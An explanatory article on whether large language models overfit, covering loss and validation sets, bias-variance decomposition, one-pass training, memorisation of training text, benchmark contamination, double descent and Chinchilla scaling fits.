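# Whether large language models overfit their training data, and what validation loss means when the training data cover almost everything

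## What overfitting is and how it is measured

A model overfits when it fits features of its training sample that do not hold in new data. It then usually performs well on the training examples and worse on fresh examples from the same source. A large language model is a statistical model of text with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these by training the model on a corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of words. So many parameters could in principle store a great deal of that text. Researchers disagree about whether these models overfit, partly because people use the word for at least three different measurements.

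### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During training, the model predicts the next token throughout the corpus, and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The text supplies the correct answers, so no one has to label it.

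Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, give an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The model assigns "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. Raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their sum gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The cross-entropy loss for a prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. A model that gave each of the four tokens a probability of 0.25 would have a loss of about 1.39 in either case, and a model that gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

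The loss on a text is the average loss over its tokens. For one prediction of each kind above, that is (0.82 + 2.53) / 2, or about 1.67. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to this average. Here the perplexity is about 5.3, which means the model did as well as one guessing among 5.3 equally likely tokens. Both measures are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently.

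The logarithm makes the loss very large when a model gives a very low probability to the word that actually comes next. A crude model that predicts only from counts of which word followed which in its corpus gives zero probability to any pair of words the corpus lacked. Sooner or later a new text will contain such a pair, and the model's loss will be infinite. This is about as pure a case of overfitting as language offers, and builders of the older word-counting models avoided it by reserving a little probability for pairs they had never observed. Even a model with perfect knowledge of English could not reduce the loss on new text to zero, because the next word is uncertain much of the time.

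All this describes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers then train the model on instructions and on people's preferences between answers, but the dispute over overfitting is mostly about pretraining.

### Training, validation and test sets

A model could reach a low loss on its training text by learning the language or by storing the text. To tell which, developers divide their data into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set. They keep the validation set out of training and use it to decide such things as how large to make the model and when to stop training. After making all these choices, they use the test set for a final measurement.

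The separate test set is needed because choosing the version of a model that scores best on a set of questions is a kind of fitting to those questions. Suppose a developer compares twenty versions on 100 questions, and each version would answer 70% correctly in the long run. Chance typically moves each score by four or five points. If the versions err independently, the best one will score about 79%, nine points above its long-run accuracy by chance alone.

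For a language model, the validation set is usually a held-out slice of the training corpus, and the validation loss is the cross-entropy loss on that slice. The test set is more often a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that many developers share. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Validation and test results therefore commonly use different metrics as well as different data. Both are reliable only if the held-out material is new to the model.

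### Three things called overfitting

The *generalisation gap* is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. Nearly every fitted model has one, since fitting lowers the loss on the training examples in particular. A gap alone is therefore weak evidence that anything has gone wrong.

A *rising validation loss* is more serious. Early in training, the training and validation losses normally fall together. If the validation loss then starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, the model is fitting peculiarities of the training text and getting worse at predicting other text. The common remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the parameters from before the validation loss started to rise.

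A benchmark score is *inflated* if it is higher than the model would get on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. The best-known cause is contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this can easily happen with MMLU, because its questions are on the web, where most training text comes from. Picking the best of many models by benchmark score has a similar effect, for the reason given in the example of the twenty versions.

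These come apart in practice. Imagine a training run in which the training loss falls from 2.5 to 1.9 and the validation loss from 2.6 to 2.2. The gap has tripled, from 0.1 to 0.3, and yet the model predicts new text better than it ever did. (The converse fails: a validation loss that rises while the training loss falls always widens the gap.)

Memorizing test questions can inflate a model's benchmark score without visibly widening the gap between its training and validation loss. At a hundred tokens a question, MMLU comes to about 1.6 million tokens. Dolma, an open English corpus, has three trillion, so a full copy of MMLU would make up about one token in every two million. A model could memorize every answer with almost no change in its average loss over the corpus.

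Validation loss can even get worse while accuracy improves. Suppose that at each of two places in a validation text, a model gives the right token a probability of 0.45 and one other token 0.55. Its top guess is wrong both times, and its average loss is 0.80. After more training, it gives the right token 0.9 in one place and 0.01 in the other. Its accuracy has risen from zero to 50%, but its average loss has risen to 2.36, so by validation loss it has overfitted badly.

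### Bias, variance and noise

The classical explanation of overfitting comes from regression, where a model predicts a number and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Let the outcome be *y* = *f*(*x*) + noise, where the noise averages zero and has variance σ². Now imagine drawing many training sets from the same source and fitting the same kind of model to each. At any given *x* the fitted models' predictions scatter around some average prediction, and

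expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

The bias is the difference between the average prediction and the true value *f*(*x*). The variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from their average. The noise term is σ², which no model can remove. The section *Bias and Variance Trade-Off* in the textbook *Probability for Data Science* proves the decomposition by writing the error of a prediction as its difference from the average prediction plus the difference between that average and the truth, and then squaring the sum. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average are zero on average.

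In the bias-variance tradeoff, a more flexible model can usually come closer to the truth on average, which lowers the bias, but it also fits the random variation in each training set more closely, which raises the variance.

A straight line fitted to ten noisy points has two coefficients, while a ninth-degree polynomial has ten, enough to pass through every point exactly. The same textbook's section *Overfitting* derives exact formulas for the error of a model with *d* coefficients fitted to *N* points, when the model can represent the true relation. The expected training error is σ²(1 − *d*/*N*), where σ² is the variance of the noise, and the expected error on new measurements at the same values of *x* is σ²(1 + *d*/*N*). Fund's lecture notes *Bias and variance for linear regression* derive the second formula from the bias-variance decomposition, by adding a bias of zero, a variance of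 σ²*d*/*N* and noise of σ².

If σ² is 1 and the true relationship is a straight line, the fitted line has a training error of 0.8 and an error of 1.2 on new data. The polynomial has a training error of zero and an error of 2.0 on new data.

Even that makes the polynomial look better than it is, because the formula covers only the ten values of *x* in the training set. If the points are evenly spaced, the variance of the polynomial's prediction is about 38 times the noise variance halfway between the last two points, and 184,755 times the noise variance one step beyond the last point. The corresponding figures for the line are 0.29 and 0.47.

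When the true relationship is a straight line, the polynomial's expected error is never lower than the line's. Suppose instead that the true relationship is a curve that the polynomial can match exactly, while the best possible straight line has a mean squared error of 0.5 against it. The line then has a squared bias of 0.5, and the expected errors, again at the training values of *x*, are as follows.

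| Points | Line, training data | Line, new data | Polynomial, training data | Polynomial, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.70 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 16 | 1.38 | 1.63 | 0.38 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 1.48 | 1.52 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

More data reduce the variance but not the bias. The polynomial's variance falls from 1.0 with ten points to 0.1 with a hundred and 0.01 with a thousand, while the line's error stays near 1.5. The line is the better model with ten points, the two tie at sixteen, and the polynomial is better after that. At a hundred points the polynomial's generalisation gap is five times the line's, 0.20 against 0.04, but it still predicts much better, so choosing the model with the smaller gap would be a mistake.

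Language models minimise cross-entropy rather than squared error, but a similar decomposition applies. Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, proves that the same three-way split holds for a family of losses that includes squared error and, once one adds a term that does not depend on the prediction, cross-entropy. The centre around which the predictions scatter depends on the loss. For cross-entropy, one finds it by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, exponentiating the averages and rescaling the results to sum to one.

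In an example with two possible tokens, the first has a true probability of 0.8, and two models trained on different samples give it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The plain average of the predictions is 0.7, but the central prediction in the cross-entropy sense is 0.75. The noise, meaning the loss of a perfect model, is 0.500. The bias term, measured from 0.8 to 0.75, is 0.007, and the variance term is 0.112. The three terms add up to 0.619, which equals the average loss of the two models.

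Heskes (2025) proved in *Bias-variance decompositions* that the losses in Pfau's family, together with versions of them under a change of variables, are the only ones that split cleanly into bias and variance, given some mild conditions such as a loss of zero only for a perfect prediction. Validation loss therefore has a bias part and a variance part in a strict sense, unlike a benchmark's percentage score, which counts right and wrong answers.

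### Why language models were a hard case

In the formulas above, overfitting grows with *d*/*N*, the number of parameters per data point. By that measure, a model with billions of parameters looks likely to overfit badly. Fund notes that once the parameters outnumber the data points, least squares no longer has a unique solution, and many different parameter settings fit the training data perfectly. *Probability for Data Science* fits polynomials to 20 points from a fourth-degree curve. A 50th-degree polynomial had a training error of about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, against 0.0063 for a fourth-degree one, but it plunged towards minus infinity where the true value was near zero. According to the textbook, the error on new data should increase as parameters are added, though researchers have since found settings where it falls again, a pattern they call double descent.

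But the training data grew too. The web corpus C4 holds 156 billion tokens, and Dolma holds three trillion, nearly twenty times as many. A hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters, trained once through Dolma, would have 300 tokens for every parameter. Under the linear formula, its variance would be 1/300 of the noise, which is negligible. I would not rely on either this figure or the earlier, alarming one, because the formula is for linear models with independent noise. The tokens of a document depend heavily on one another, and a neural network's parameter is not a free coefficient like a polynomial's.

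Most language models also train on most of their text only once or a few times. The first time a model processes a batch, it has not yet trained on that text, so its loss on the batch is a loss on new text. In a single pass over text without repeats, the training loss recorded along the way is therefore almost guaranteed to stay close to the validation loss, and a small gap between them is unremarkable.

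But the same licence or news story can appear on many web pages, and the filters developers use to remove duplicates miss copies that don't meet their matching criteria. A model may therefore train on the same paragraph hundreds of times in one pass over the corpus, and this repetition will barely affect a loss averaged over trillions of tokens.

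## Three answers to whether language models overfit

Some researchers conclude that large language models hardly overfit, because the loss recorded during a single pass over fresh text is measured on text the model has not yet trained on. Others object that the same models can reproduce long passages of their training text word for word. Another objection is that a high test score is weak evidence that a model can solve new problems if the corpus contains the test questions, or other questions that teach the same solutions.

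### One pass over the data

*Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) first explains why repeated training on a fixed set of examples does cause overfitting. A model reaches the lowest possible training loss by assigning a probability of 1 to whatever followed each training input. Such a model is certain even when the outcome was partly due to chance, so it is overconfident on new examples.

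Now suppose the model processes each example only once. Let *w* be its current parameters, *B* the next batch, and *L*(*w*) the average loss over the whole distribution, meaning the source from which the examples come. The parameters *w* depend only on earlier batches. If *B* is a fresh draw from the source, it is independent of *w*, and therefore

expected loss on *B*, given *w* = *L*(*w*)

expected gradient on *B*, given *w* = gradient of *L*(*w*).

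The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Since *L*(*w*) is the loss we would measure on an unlimited test set, each step lowers the test loss on average if it is small enough. The loss recorded just before the step is an unbiased estimate of the test loss at that moment.

In a second pass, *w* already depends on *B*, so the expected loss on *B* is usually lower than *L*(*w*). The gradient step then partly fits *w* to *B* in particular.

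For example, suppose a fair coin lands heads in 7 of 10 flips. The prediction that best fits those flips is a 0.7 chance of heads, and its average loss on them is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.611 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. On new flips, heads and tails are equally likely, so its expected loss is −(0.5 ln 0.7 + 0.5 ln 0.3), or 0.780 nats. The best possible prediction for new flips, 0.5, has an expected loss of 0.693 nats.

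A rule can instead set the probability of heads before each flip, at (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). Its average loss on any run of 7 heads and 3 tails is 0.719, whatever the order. Over all the runs of ten flips that a fair coin can produce, its loss averages 0.745, exactly what the same ten predictions would average on new flips. Setting the probability to the share of heads after all ten flips gives an average loss of 0.640 on those flips, lower than any prediction can average on new flips of a fair coin.

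The rule's loss of 0.745 is still worse than 0.693, because ten flips are too few to reveal that the coin is fair. Using a single pass removes the bias from the recorded loss but not the error from having finite data. After the 7 heads and 3 tails, the rule puts the probability of heads at 2/3, which gives a loss of 0.752 on new flips but only 0.613 on the ten flips that produced it. So a single pass can produce a generalisation gap. The recorded loss doesn't include this gap because each flip's loss is recorded before the rule is updated on that flip.

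Aitchison measures overfitting by calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the tokens it gives a 70% probability are correct. Aitchison notes that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 was well calibrated at predicting tokens after pretraining. Bayesian methods, which average over the many parameter settings that are plausible given the data, are traditionally used to prevent overconfidence. Aitchison argues that they have the same objective as one-pass training, so they should bring no advantage there. Aitchison makes an exception for a model that starts out overfitted and then trains only briefly, since it may stay overfitted.

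The advice to use each text once is older. Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, pointed out that developers were then training for tens or hundreds of epochs (passes over the training set). By Komatsuzaki's count, BERT was trained for 40 epochs and the first GPT for 100. One experiment compared training a model with 45 million parameters for ten epochs on 45 million tokens and for one epoch on 450 million. The one-epoch run took 20,000 updates to match the best loss the other run reached in 65,000. Dropout, a standard protection against overfitting that randomly disables parts of the network during training, only slowed the one-epoch run. Komatsuzaki concluded that a separate validation set was no longer crucial.

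Many researchers have since used the training loss in place of the test loss. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a paper on how to divide computing power between model size and training data, used the smoothed training loss. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) compared the two losses where both were available and found that they agreed to within roughly the sampling error of the validation loss. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) still uses the smoothed training loss as its main measure.

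The substitution depends on the two conditions in the derivation. The first is that every batch is a fresh draw. Further epochs violate it, which is why *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) rejects training loss as a measure for models that repeat their data. Duplicates inside the corpus violate it for the texts concerned, since a second copy amounts to a second pass. (If new text from the source contains the same copies just as often, the estimate stays unbiased. But then part of the "new" text is text the model has already processed.)

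The other condition is that the test text comes from the same source as the training text. In *Predictable Scale* (2025), the best smoothed training loss was 2.279 and the best validation loss was 2.038. The validation loss was probably lower because the validation text was easier to predict, and overfitting cannot explain a difference in that direction. The same learning rate and batch size gave the lowest loss on both, so the training loss was still a good guide for choosing them. Benchmarks differ from the training text much more than validation text does. As *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out, developers train models to predict tokens and then evaluate them on quite different tasks, so the usual comparison of training and test results does not apply.

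### Passages the model can reproduce

Researchers who study extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce its training text, look at individual passages instead of averages. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) found that language models memorise unusual random strings in their training data long before they reach their best performance on new data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that large models had an average training loss only slightly lower than their validation loss, but the researchers still extracted many training texts verbatim. The training loss on some texts was anomalously low.

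The strongest reason to call this overfitting is that the exact wording of one article is a feature of the training sample that mostly does not recur in new text. Extraction tests usually use continuations of 50 tokens, and a model with a loss of 2 nats per token would give such a continuation a probability of *e*⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. In *How much more extraction risk do we find*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured a probability of 0.14 for one passage of *The Great Gatsby* with Llama 1 13B. General knowledge of English could not produce a probability that high. They write that memorisation "may indicate overfitting rather than generalization".

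One defence is that the copied text comes from the user's prompt rather than the model. After *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 over articles that its models reproduced, the company called the newspaper's prompts a misuse of the product. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick also contains the day's lead article, if one knows how to look at it. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) reply in *The Files are in the Computer* that the text is in the model itself. They define a piece of training data as memorised if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece.

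If a prompt contains most of an article, the model's completing it proves little about memorisation. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that a few opening words are enough to get nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel out of Llama 3.1 70B. Those words carry almost no information about the rest of the book, so the rest must come from the model's parameters. The same study found that most models do not memorise most books, so this is evidence about particular texts and not about the corpus as a whole.

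### When the best predictor has to memorise

Memorising a training example may also be the right thing to do. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proves this for a simple classification problem, in which a model learns to label examples.

The examples come from many subpopulations, such as photographs of different bird species from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, so some will occur exactly once in a sample of *n* examples. Suppose that the label of one of these singletons cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. If its subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/*n*, more examples of it are likely to appear, and memorising the label lowers the error on new data by about 1/*n*. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorising the label gains almost nothing. A learner cannot tell from one example which case applies, so to benefit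 from the useful labels it must memorise the useless ones too.

Feldman's theorem, in the form that counts only singletons, is

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the model labels wrongly,

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it occurred once in the sample.

Feldman works out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, in which the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. If there are ten equally common classes, a model that guesses the singletons' labels gets nine in ten wrong. This adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to the best possible error of about 15%. The argument also applies to mislabelled singletons, as long as a label is more likely to be right than any alternative.

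Feldman defines the memorisation of a label as the probability that the model predicts it after training with the example, minus the probability after training without it. Averaged over the training set, this difference equals the generalisation gap in error rates, apart from a negligible correction. The most accurate classifier in Feldman's problem therefore has a large gap, and closing the gap would make it less accurate. The equality also suggests how a language model can have a small average gap and still reproduce some texts, by memorising very little about most examples and a great deal about a few.

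A label contains much less information than a passage, however. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) extend the result to whole examples, including in a simplified version of next-token prediction. They prove that in some problems every nearly optimal learner must store a constant fraction of the information in its sample, most of it irrelevant to the task.

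For example, suppose each subpopulation consists of 1,000-bit strings in which some bits are the same in every string and the rest are random. A model that has seen only one string can't tell which bits are fixed, so it must store nearly all 1,000 to recognise the next string. About half of the random bits differ in a second string, which shows that they aren't fixed. After five strings, only one random bit in sixteen still looks fixed.

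In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) prove that the memorisation required falls in this way as examples accumulate. In one of their problems, it falls in proportion to the number of examples of the same kind. They argue that language models face many such problems because a large share of the contexts in which the models predict tokens are rare.

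Some experiments suggest that memorisation improves accuracy. Differentially private training limits memorisation by limiting how much any single example can affect a model. Feldman cites results in which it reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, though he expects better private methods to recover part of the loss. Other experiments found that privately trained models make errors mainly on atypical examples. Feldman and Zhang later removed memorised examples from image training sets, and accuracy on new images fell significantly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites similar findings for language tasks but says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025)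 goes further than Feldman and argues that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them.

For language models, the argument's weakest premise is that a learner cannot tell useful singletons from useless ones. Brown and colleagues call this premise a crucial ingredient of their proof. They also assume that the subpopulations are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language. Text contains clues about which singletons are useful. For example, a telephone number and the name of a town's river may each occur once in a corpus, but a model could learn from thousands of other telephone numbers that new text rarely repeats one.

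The argument also fits rare texts better than famous ones. A bestselling novel exists in many copies and quotations, so the need to store texts that appear only once does not explain why a model has memorised it. A simpler defence is that people keep quoting the book, and a model that completes a quotation correctly has predicted new text well. That justifies storing the popular lines, but not the whole book.

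### When the corpus contains the test

A model's benchmark scores can be inflated even if its gap is small and whatever it memorised was useful. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) argues that a "true hold-out", meaning a strict separation of training data from test data, "has never been tried" for language models.

Developers remove exact copies of test questions from the training data by searching for matching text. This can miss semantic duplicates, which are training items that are worded differently from a test question but that a model can still learn from how to solve it. For example, an exercise about flattening a nested list has the same solution whatever its variables are called. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for every question in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems,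 in the training data of the open model Olmo 3.

They also define *shallow* generalisation, a kind of learning between recall and general skill. It occurs when training on duplicates of some questions in a benchmark raises scores on the other questions, but not on related benchmarks. Holding back half of a benchmark does not guard against this, because the score on that half rises too.

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, gives a more general account, describing what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns stored records exactly, a language model on this account rebuilds a likely completion word by word from the patterns in its corpus. It can therefore produce new combinations but cannot guarantee that they are correct. Kambhampati compares benchmarks to the interview question about why manhole covers are round.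 The question may have tested reasoning when it was first asked, but now it mostly tests whether candidates have studied lists of interview questions.

To test whether GPT-4 was planning or retrieving, Kambhampati's group gave it problems from Blocks World, a standard set of puzzles about stacking blocks. It solved about 30%, but its accuracy fell sharply when they renamed the objects and actions and kept the logic the same. Conventional planning programs could still solve the renamed problems. This is good evidence that GPT-4 depended on familiar wording, but weaker evidence that it was only retrieving, since people would probably also find a puzzle harder if its words no longer suggested what the actions did. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so the result may not apply to current models.

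Kambhampati's group has extended its doubts to reasoning models, which generate long intermediate text before they answer. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) warns against assuming that this text corresponds to the computation inside the model.

Recall remains a problem for evaluation in 2026. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) found that frontier models retrieve values from public molecular datasets digit by digit. Asking such a model to predict those values would therefore partly test its memory. The models retrieved less at their minimum reasoning settings, which suggests that extended reasoning can improve recall as well as problem-solving. A higher score with more reasoning therefore does not rule out retrieval.

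Spiesberger and colleagues claim that part of the progress on benchmarks may be shallow, not that the progress is illusory. They also consider an objection to their whole project, which is that if developers can bring every common task into the training data, users may not care whether a model could handle tasks outside it. They accept that this may be true in practice, but they want developers to acknowledge that the resulting scores no longer measure performance on unseen kinds of problem.

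### Disagreements of fact and of wording

Some of the dispute is about what "overfitting" means. Aitchison's claim that one-pass training does not cause overfitting and the extraction researchers' finding that models store whole passages can both be true of the same model. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* uses "overfitting" only for the average gap, and has a section headed "Memorization Does Not Require Overfitting". Cooper and colleagues are willing to apply the word to memorised passages. Someone who accepts every measurement on both sides could still choose either usage. A benchmark score inflated by semantic duplicates is a further case, which both the average gap and a search for verbatim passages can miss.

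Other disagreements are about facts. The one-pass argument is mathematically sound, but how well it applies to real training depends on how often text is repeated in the corpus and how much of the validation text has a near copy in the training text. The extraction results leave open whether storing a passage improves predictions on other text, as Feldman's theory implies for rare examples, or only uses up capacity. The answer depends on the passage, even though a model may store a rare fact, a famous speech and someone's address in the same way. Researchers can test whether storing a passage helps by removing texts from the training set, as Feldman and Zhang did with images.

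The third factual question is how much lower a model's benchmark score would be on problems with no equivalent in the training data. Kambhampati's account predicts a much lower score. But unless it also specifies how different a problem must be from the training data before retrieval fails, one can describe almost any success as approximate retrieval.

Validation loss may be unable to answer this last question even when the validation text is entirely new. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested models during pretraining on a small set of tasks that distinguish pattern-matching from generalisation. The models switched between the two suddenly and often, while their loss appeared stable. If that holds for larger models, two versions of a model with nearly the same loss can differ in how well they handle problems unlike their training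 data.

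## Whether the bias-variance tradeoff holds for very large training sets

The bias-variance decomposition is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any model and any amount of training data. The tradeoff is an empirical claim that, of two models trained on the same data, the larger has less bias and more variance. If so, beyond some size the added variance outweighs the reduction in bias, and a plot of test error against model size is U-shaped. Researchers now know many cases in which test error falls again as model size increases further.

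### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named the fuller curve in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. In one experiment, they trained classifiers on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Each classifier computed weighted sums of random functions of the image, called features. Training changed only the weights, so the number of features measured the model's size. The researchers chose the weights with the lowest squared error on the training images. When many choices fitted perfectly, they took the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

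With few features, the test error followed the U-shaped curve. It peaked at 10,000 features, one for each training image, where the classifier had just enough features to fit them all but could not classify new images. With more features, the test error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. The best predictor came from the limit of infinitely many features.

The interpolation threshold is the size at which a model can first fit its training data exactly. Ordinary linear regression shows why the error peaks there. Suppose a regression is trained on 100 examples with independent, normally distributed features and a noise variance of 1, and again uses the smallest coefficients when many sets fit. With *d* features, the variance part of the expected error on new examples is *d*/(99 − *d*) below the threshold and 100/(*d* − 101) above it.

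| Features | 10 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.11 | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

With around 100 features, there is essentially one way to fit the data exactly, and it often needs very large coefficients, so a small change in the noise changes the predictions greatly. With 1,000 features, there are infinitely many exact fits. The one with the smallest coefficients spreads each noisy value over many features, so the noise has little effect on predictions at other points. The tradeoff holds only in the left half of the table, although the bias-variance decomposition holds in every column.

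The largest model can have low variance and still predict poorly because its bias is large. If all 1,000 features matter equally, for example, the smallest-coefficient fit to 100 examples captures on average only a tenth of the signal's strength. Belkin and colleagues attribute their classifiers' success to a match between method and problem: small weights give smooth functions, which suit digits.

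In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same curve in modern neural networks. They trained versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, for 4,000 epochs on small photographs, after giving 15% of the training images random labels. As they widened the network, its test error fell, rose and fell again. The peak was highest with noisy labels, but it also appeared without them in some settings.

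Nakkiran and colleagues predict where the peak falls using a training procedure's *effective model complexity*, which they define as the largest number of examples on which it reaches a training error near zero. The peak comes where this number is close to the number of examples actually used. Training for longer raises the complexity, so a large network can pass through the peak during a single run. Adding data moves the peak towards larger models. In their German-to-English translation experiments, some models trained on 18,000 examples did worse than models of the same size trained on 4,000, because the extra data had moved the peak to their size. Early stopping usually removed the peak, and they found no case in which more data hurt a model stopped at the best moment.

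*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) tests how much of the peak comes from relying on one fitted model. Every label in the experiment was random, so with ten classes the best possible prediction gives each class a probability of 0.1, for a loss of ln 10, or 2.303 nats. Near the threshold, individual networks had an average loss of 8.66 nats, which corresponds to giving the actual label a probability of about 1 in 5,800. The researchers then used a noisy form of training to sample networks that were plausible given the data. At the same network size, the average of these networks' predictions had a loss of 2.303 nats.

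Most of the peak in that experiment therefore came from relying on a single network when many others fitted the data but made different predictions. Averaging doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the average of 16 conventionally trained networks still had a peak, though a smaller one. The networks were also small, and the sampling only approximated the ideal procedure in the accompanying theory.

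The number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's complexity. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses on a given set of inputs. As networks grew past the threshold, this number kept rising for training inputs but fell for test inputs. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, similarly argues that during the second descent, larger models fit the training data about equally well but can be easier to compress.

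### Where language models fall on the curve

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. They suggest this may be because standard training methods already restrain overfitting. The size of the corpus is a more basic reason.

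To reach the interpolation threshold, a language model would have to give nearly every token in its corpus a probability close to 1, which would require storing everything about the text that it could not predict from general patterns. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to *EfficientLLM* (2025). At a loss of 1.94 nats per token, or 2.8 bits, the unpredictable part of that corpus comes to about 3.9 trillion bits. If a model can store about 4 bits per parameter, as measurements of capacity suggest, Chinchilla could store 280 billion bits, about a fourteenth of the amount required.

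On these figures the threshold is near 1.4 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla had 20, which puts it well on the data-rich side of the peak. This is weaker evidence than the experiments on images, because it estimates where the peak should be without requiring anyone to train a model there. Belkin and colleagues made a similar estimate for ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in a thousand classes. A network might need a billion parameters to fit ImageNet exactly, more than many image networks had, so they considered the classical U-shaped curve the better guide there.

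The tradeoff may thus still apply to language models, but with little added variance. In the linear example, a model with 20 data points per coefficient has a variance of about 5% of the noise. Doubling the number of coefficients raises that to 11%, but the larger model still predicts better if it reduces bias by more than the increase in variance. The percentages don't apply to neural networks, but the reasoning does. When data are abundant, bias is a larger problem than variance, and a bigger model usually predicts better.

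The amount of data and the way developers use it protect large language models from overfitting. The translation models that showed double descent were transformers, like today's language models, but they trained repeatedly on small datasets.

### Limits of the model and limits of the data

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, fitted a formula to the losses of several hundred training runs. With *N* now standing for the number of parameters and *D* for the number of training tokens, it is

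*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The next term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the last is the loss added by the finite data. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the three terms are roughly 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16, and they total 1.94 when added before rounding.

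*Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reconstructed the data from a plot in the original paper and found that the formula fitted them poorly with the published constants. Refitting it gave *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The table applies both fits to Chinchilla and to Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used about the same amount of computing but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

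| | *E* | Finite model | Finite data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2022 fit | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Gopher, 2022 fit | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla, corrected | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |
| Gopher, corrected | 1.82 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |

(Rounding makes some rows differ from their totals by 0.01.)

Under both fits, Chinchilla has a lower predicted loss than Gopher, because Gopher's shortage of data raises its loss more than its larger size lowers it. But the correction halves Chinchilla's data term, leaving it about equal to the model term. It also changes *E* by 0.13, which is more than Chinchilla's entire model term. *E* is an extrapolation to infinite model size and data, so it would be rash to treat it as a measurement of the randomness in language.

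The three terms resemble noise, bias and variance, since a finite model can't represent every pattern and a finite sample doesn't contain them all, but the data term includes more than variance. Variance is the scatter among models trained on different samples, and measuring it requires training the same model repeatedly on fresh samples. The data term includes any loss that more tokens would remove. Some of that loss is scatter, but some comes from facts that never occurred in the corpus, and some from stopping early, because in a single pass fewer tokens also mean fewer updates.

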